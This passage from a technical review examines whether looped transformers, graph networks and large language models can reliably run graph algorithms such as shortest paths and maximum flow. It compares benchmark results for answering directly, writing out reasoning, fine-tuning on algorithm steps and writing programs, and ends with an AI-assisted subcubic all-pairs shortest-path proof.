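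The discrete-state networks for sorting also rounded their states. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, used the same idea to evaluate logical formulas, arithmetic expressions and nested operations on lists. They prove that their design, with the right weights, evaluates logical formulas of any depth, and the trained version needs only 280 parameters for this task. After training on expressions nested one or two deep, the networks solved every test problem at depths of 3 to 30, some of them over 41,000 tokens long. This required several conditions:

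- Every operation has brackets around it, so the network can find the next ones to evaluate by counting brackets.
- A fixed mask restricts attention to the innermost expressions.
- After each loop, every position holds either an exact symbol or nothing.
- The network stops when no brackets remain.

Ordinary looped transformers trained on the same examples failed almost immediately, even though the researchers specified how many loops to use. On logical formulas, the best version fell from 100% at depth 2 to 61% at depth 3, where guessing gives 50%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from rounding, because the successful design also has the mask and the bracket counter. The brackets also show the structure of the expression, so the network never has to choose between possible parse trees.

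A step can also be repeated without rounding if it is accurate enough. Nerem and colleagues trained a Bellman–Ford step to this accuracy with a penalty on unneeded parameters. Relying on accuracy probably suits shortest paths better than rounding does, since distances can take any value and have no fixed list of symbols to round to.

### What this means for the other explanations

Depth is necessary for these tasks but not sufficient. Ito and colleagues' ordinary looped transformers ran the right number of loops but still failed one level beyond their training data. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, replacing one vector fixed most of the errors without adding a loop.

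The results also show that producing an answer one token at a time isn't the only cause of accumulating errors, since errors also build up in looped transformers, which write nothing between steps. Writing a token even has an advantage, because it turns an imprecise vector into an exact symbol. But this isn't enough by itself. When Altabaa and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer to write out every step, it worked only on graphs of up to about 40 nodes. At each step, the model still has to find the right values in a text that keeps getting longer.

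None of these looped-transformer studies trains on shortest paths with edge lengths, on maximum flow or on parsing an ambiguous grammar. Yang and colleagues' connectivity task is related to shortest paths, but the network only has to decide whether a path exists. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Its network receives the input piece by piece, runs five loops on each piece and carries its state forward. After training on mazes of 19 by 19 cells, it predicted shortest routes through mazes of 39 by 39 from a series of partial views better than a looped transformer did.

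The same design also learned to predict closing brackets. Trained on strings of at most 40 symbols, it still got about 80% of its predictions right on strings of 100,000. The brackets came in 30 types but were never nested more than five deep, so a fixed amount of memory is enough for this task. The direct evidence on context-free recognition more generally comes from Jerad and colleagues' experiment, in which repeating layers brought only small gains.

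Maximum flow would be a harder test of rounding. If all the capacities are whole numbers, the network could round the flow on each edge to a whole number after every loop. But rounding the edges separately can violate flow conservation, so the next loop could start from an invalid flow.

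## Do large language models overcome the failures?

A large language model can answer a question about a graph immediately, write out its reasoning first, or write a program and run it. Models still do badly when they answer immediately. Written reasoning helps a great deal. By September 2026, the strongest models tested could often find the length of a search more than a hundred steps long, though they made more mistakes as the searches grew. Writing a program removes most of the difficulty on standard problems, because an ordinary computer carries out the algorithm.

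### Answering at once

A model that answers immediately has only a fixed number of layers, so the depth explanation predicts that it will fail on long searches. In September 2026, *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues) tested this prediction with Petri nets. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions between them. A transition can fire when its input places hold enough tokens. Firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in the output places.

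Each arrangement of tokens is a state, and each firing moves the net from one state to another. Questions about what a net can do are therefore reachability and shortest-path questions on a graph of states. The model isn't given this graph and has to work out the states from the rules, without tools.

On a quarter of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.3% at its medium reasoning setting and 25.7% with reasoning switched off. Guessing would score about 25%. The prompt asked for a step-by-step explanation in both cases. With reasoning off, the model sometimes wrote an explanation as long as its usual reasoning, but often stated a count of states without deriving it. Extra tokens evidently help only if the model has learned to compute with them.

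*MVGraph* (October 2026), a benchmark that presents graphs as images, had a similar result. Its 14 models averaged between 1.9% and 6.4% without a reasoning phase. Many scored much higher on its maximum-flow task, but that task only requires choosing a pair of consecutive snapshots from a sequence of three or four. There are only two or three such pairs, so a model can often guess correctly without computing any flow.

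### Writing out the reasoning

*Colorful Talks with Graphs* (Zangari, Baghershahi and Medya, February 2026) prompted older models to think step by step. On graphs of 10 to 30 nodes, GPT-4o gave the right shortest-path length 87.8% of the time but the right maximum flow only 33.3% of the time, even though every edge had a capacity of 1. On sparse graphs of 50 to 100 nodes, the baseline, apparently run on the study's default model, GPT-3.5, scored 7.59% on shortest paths and 2.53% on maximum flow.

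The difficulty of running a long algorithm can't alone explain a score as low as 2.53%. Many of the larger graphs were simple paths. If every capacity is 1, the maximum flow between any two nodes on a path is 1, so a model that always answered 1 would have got all of those graphs right. The exact figure is also doubtful, because the study reports 5% for the same baseline on 50-node graphs in this comparison but 45% in another.

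Zangari and colleagues raised the 2.53% to between 16% and 18% by adding labels or colour words to the nodes. A separate program assigned these by repeatedly relabelling each node according to its neighbours' labels, much as a graph network updates its vectors. They gave the language model some information about the graph's wider structure that it would otherwise have to infer from the list of edges.

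The input format matters for reasoning models too, though less. *GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced GT Bench, which presents each of 24 graph problems in four formats: ordinary prose, structured text, an adjacency matrix and adjacency lists, which give each node's neighbours. The graphs have 14 to 20 nodes for shortest paths and 11 to 20 for maximum flow and minimum cut. The table gives each model's accuracy over all 24 problems in its best and worst formats.

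| Model | Best format | Worst format | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Lists, 47.6% | Structured text, 43.7% | 3.9 |
| QwQ-32B | Lists, 71.3% | Matrix, 62.1% | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Matrix, 82.5% | Structured text, 80.6% | 1.9 |
| o3-mini | Lists, 90.2% | Prose, 87.4% | 2.8 |

The last three are reasoning models, but all date from early 2025 or before, so the table is weak evidence of how well current models do. It does show that the format can change a capable model's score by nine points. The effect was larger on single tasks, with accuracy on connectivity in sparse graphs ranging from 60.5% to 89.1%. Adjacency lists tended to work best for finding paths, probably because they group the edges that an algorithm would follow next. Giving GPT-4o all four formats at once lowered its score to 40.3%.

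For late-2026 models, PetriBench is the more useful test. In one task, the model must count the different states a net can reach within three firings. In another, it must find the fewest firings that put a given number of tokens in a given place. This number is a shortest-path length, and it is 20–50 on easy nets, 80–110 on medium ones and 140–170 on hard ones. The table shows each model's results at its highest tested reasoning setting.

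| Model | Reachable states: easy | Medium | Hard | Fewest firings: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.2% | 95.8% | 86.2% | 91.8% | 81.5% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.5% | 91.8% | 72.2% | 82.0% | 64.8% | 54.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.2% | 59.5% | 27.0% | 99.8% | 94.8% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.0% | 63.0% | 29.0% | 98.5% | 74.2% | 7.8% |

These scores are far higher than the 2025 models could have been expected to reach, and stronger models have come out since. In Petri nets with around 200 places and 200 transitions, Grok 4.6 found the length of a shortest sequence of 140 to 170 firings about three times in four. But every model lost accuracy as the problems grew, and no model was best at both tasks.

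More reasoning helped a great deal. On all of PetriBench's hard questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.3% at its medium setting, 59.8% at high and 77.8% at the highest. The depth explanation predicts this gain, because each written token lets the model apply its layers again to what it has already worked out. Gemini 3.8 Flash was an exception, scoring 36.8% on the hard fewest-firings questions at medium effort but 7.8% at high effort. Its output limit was about half that of the other three models, so some of its longer attempts may have reached the limit before finishing.

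The remaining errors fit the argument that mistakes add up over a long answer. Koussios and colleagues sampled 2,960 wrong answers and looked for the first mistake in each. As reasoning effort rose, the models made fewer mistakes in searching and counting, but about as many in applying the rules of a single firing. These rule mistakes caused most of the failures on the fewest-firings task. If every firing in an answer were equally likely to be wrong, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores would imply an error rate of roughly 0.2% per firing on easy and medium nets and 0.4% on hard ones. This estimate is rough, since the hard nets also contain more irrelevant parts, but it agrees with Tong and colleagues' finding that steps become less reliable on longer routes.

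Reasoning models have also done well on bipartite matching, a problem closely related to maximum flow. The two best models on *MVGraph*, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, scored 95% to 97% on it, but only 8% to 16% on stable matching, which adds the condition that no two nodes may prefer each other to their partners.

### Fine-tuning on an algorithm's steps

The models above learned to reason from very broad training. A language model can also be fine-tuned on the steps of one algorithm, the text equivalent of training a graph network on hints. CLRS-Text, the text version of the CLRS benchmark, lets researchers train a model on some input sizes and test it on others.

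Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, ran a similar experiment on one kind of problem, in which a player has to cross a grid to a treasure without stepping on certain squares. Any safe route counts as correct, so the task is easier than finding a shortest path. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts both images and text, on 1,000 small maps placed inside 10-by-10 grids. In these training maps, the treasure was at most 5 squares from the start along either axis. The table compares the kinds of reasoning they trained the model to write, with every map given as a list of coordinates.

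| Written reasoning | Distances 2–5 | Distances 6–9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 0% |
| A description of each move | 63% | 0% |
| The map's coordinates after each move | 79% | 36% |
| Coordinates and description | 88% | 55% |
| Steps of the A* search algorithm | 95% | 62% |
| Coordinates and description, with all shortest routes | 95% | 85% |

A* is a standard method that explores the most promising squares first. Its written steps list the squares still to explore, the squares already explored and the link from each square to the one before it. The model can therefore read the state of the search from its own text. A description of each move leaves out most of this information, and it did not help at distances beyond those in training.

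The model in the last row was trained on the same 1,000 maps, but it was shown every shortest route through each one. This raised accuracy on the longer distances from 55% to 85%, a larger gain than from switching to the steps of A*. As with the transformers trained from scratch, the choice of training examples mattered as much as the method the model imitated.

Even the model that wrote out the steps of A* had not learned a general search. It scored 89% on maps larger than those in training, but only 11% when every shortest route needed five turns and 1% when every shortest route needed eight. Most random maps have a fairly direct solution, so an ordinary test on larger maps rarely includes routes with this many turns. Adding 1,000 training maps that all required moves in four directions raised accuracy on larger maps of that type from 17% to 55%.

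Newer models did better. Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned on A*, scored 99% within the training distances and 89% beyond them. But fine-tuning can damage an ability that a model already has. Qwen3.5-2B scored 64% on the longer distances before fine-tuning, 26% after training on coordinates alone, and 76% after training on A*.

### Writing and running a program

*Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, September 2025) compared answering in words with writing a program, using GPT-4o-mini for both. To write a program, the model first states the problem in general terms, without the data. It then writes a search pattern that extracts the graph from the question, designs an algorithm, and implements it in Python. The table shows the results on three sets of questions, whose graphs have on the order of ten nodes in the first two sets and a hundred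 in the third.

| Questions from | Shortest path, in words | Shortest path, by program | Maximum flow, in words | Maximum flow, by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLGraph | 35.9% | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |
| GraphInstruct | 57.3% | 100% | 15.0% | 100% |
| GraphWiz | 8.5% | 100% | 19.3% | 100% |

The 98.3% score on maximum flow problems stated in words is hard to believe given the other two flow scores and the 17.2% that the best earlier method scored on the same questions. The test or its scoring may have made the answers easy to get right. The other five comparisons all differ in the same direction, by 43 to 92 points.

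A model that works in words has to carry out every step itself. On a graph with 100 nodes and 500 edges, Bellman–Ford may check up to 99 · 500 = 49,500 edges. Even a model that made only one mistake per 10,000 checks would complete them all correctly less than 1% of the time. The same algorithm takes about ten lines of code, whatever the size of the graph. The model has to write those lines correctly once, and the computer then repeats them without error. Copying the graph with a search pattern also avoids the mistakes a model can make when retyping a long list of edges.

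The program is also faster on large graphs. On shortest-path problems with 200 nodes, Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4o took an average of 208 seconds to answer in words, while their method took 35. On NLGraph's small graphs, their method took 24 seconds and answering in words took 10, but an existing program could be run on the next question of the same type in 0.27 seconds.

*Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, August 2026) introduced GraphGym, a benchmark with graphs of up to 10,000 nodes. The paper describes classical graph tasks as close to saturated when models can write code, because free software libraries already contain the algorithms. In one version of the test, the model receives only a file name and writes a program that loads the graph. It never reads the graph itself, so the graph's size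 hardly affects the model's part of the work. When Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, had to answer in words, its average score on GraphGym's tasks fell from 31.7% on graphs of 10 nodes to 0.5% on graphs of 10,000.

The model must still recognise the problem, choose an algorithm and state the problem correctly, which can be hard. Suppose a question describes trains passing through stations that can each handle only a certain number of trains a day. This is a maximum-flow problem, but the limits are on nodes, whereas the standard algorithm takes limits on edges. The program must first split each station into an arrival node and a departure node, joined by an edge with the station's limit as its capacity. If the model overlooks this step, the program will run correctly but solve the wrong problem.

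GraphGym makes this part harder by describing some problems as everyday situations and combining up to four tasks in one. Going from one task to four lowered scores by about 20 points on average. The researchers also used a language model to write the benchmark's own solutions, and about 20% of those programs contained errors that people had to find.

Hu and colleagues set a harder test of choosing an algorithm, using 239 programming competition problems, most of which no library function can solve directly. GPT-4o-mini scored 14.3% when it answered in words and 33.7% when it wrote programs. Results improved when stronger reasoning models designed the algorithm and GPT-4o-mini still wrote the code, so algorithm design was a large part of the difficulty in these problems.

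### Discovering a faster shortest-path algorithm

By late 2026, AI could also devise new algorithms. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) gives one for all-pairs shortest paths, the problem that Floyd–Warshall solves. In a note on the write-up from the same month, Vassilevska Williams explains that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

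Floyd–Warshall takes time proportional to n³ for a graph of n nodes. An algorithm is truly subcubic if its time grows no faster than n^(3 − ε) for some fixed ε above zero. Earlier researchers had beaten n³, but only by factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. Many theorists assumed that a truly subcubic algorithm was impossible, and used this assumption to argue that other problems were hard. The new algorithm runs in about n^2.9995 time, so the assumption is false.

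The improvement has no practical use yet. It saves a factor of n^0.0005, or less than 1% on a graph of a million nodes, even if the new method has no extra overhead. The running time would halve only on a graph of about 2^2000 nodes, a number with more than 600 digits. The result matters because it overturns a belief about what is possible, and the proof covers graphs of every size.

Finding such a proof differs from computing the distances in a particular graph. The proof has to show why a procedure works on every input, but its length does not depend on input size. Carrying out the procedure requires no new ideas, but the number of steps the model must get right grows with the graph. Finding the proof is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model would compute distances without a computer.

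Nobody has reported how the Anthropic model does when it has to work through a large graph in words, so its discovery can't be compared directly with the PetriBench scores. GPT-4o-mini gives a cleaner comparison because the same model was tested on both writing a shortest-path program and carrying out the computation itself. It wrote a correct program every time but often failed at the computation. Nerem and colleagues' small graph network can carry out Bellman–Ford steps accurately on graphs of 1,000 nodes, but it can't describe the algorithm or propose another one.
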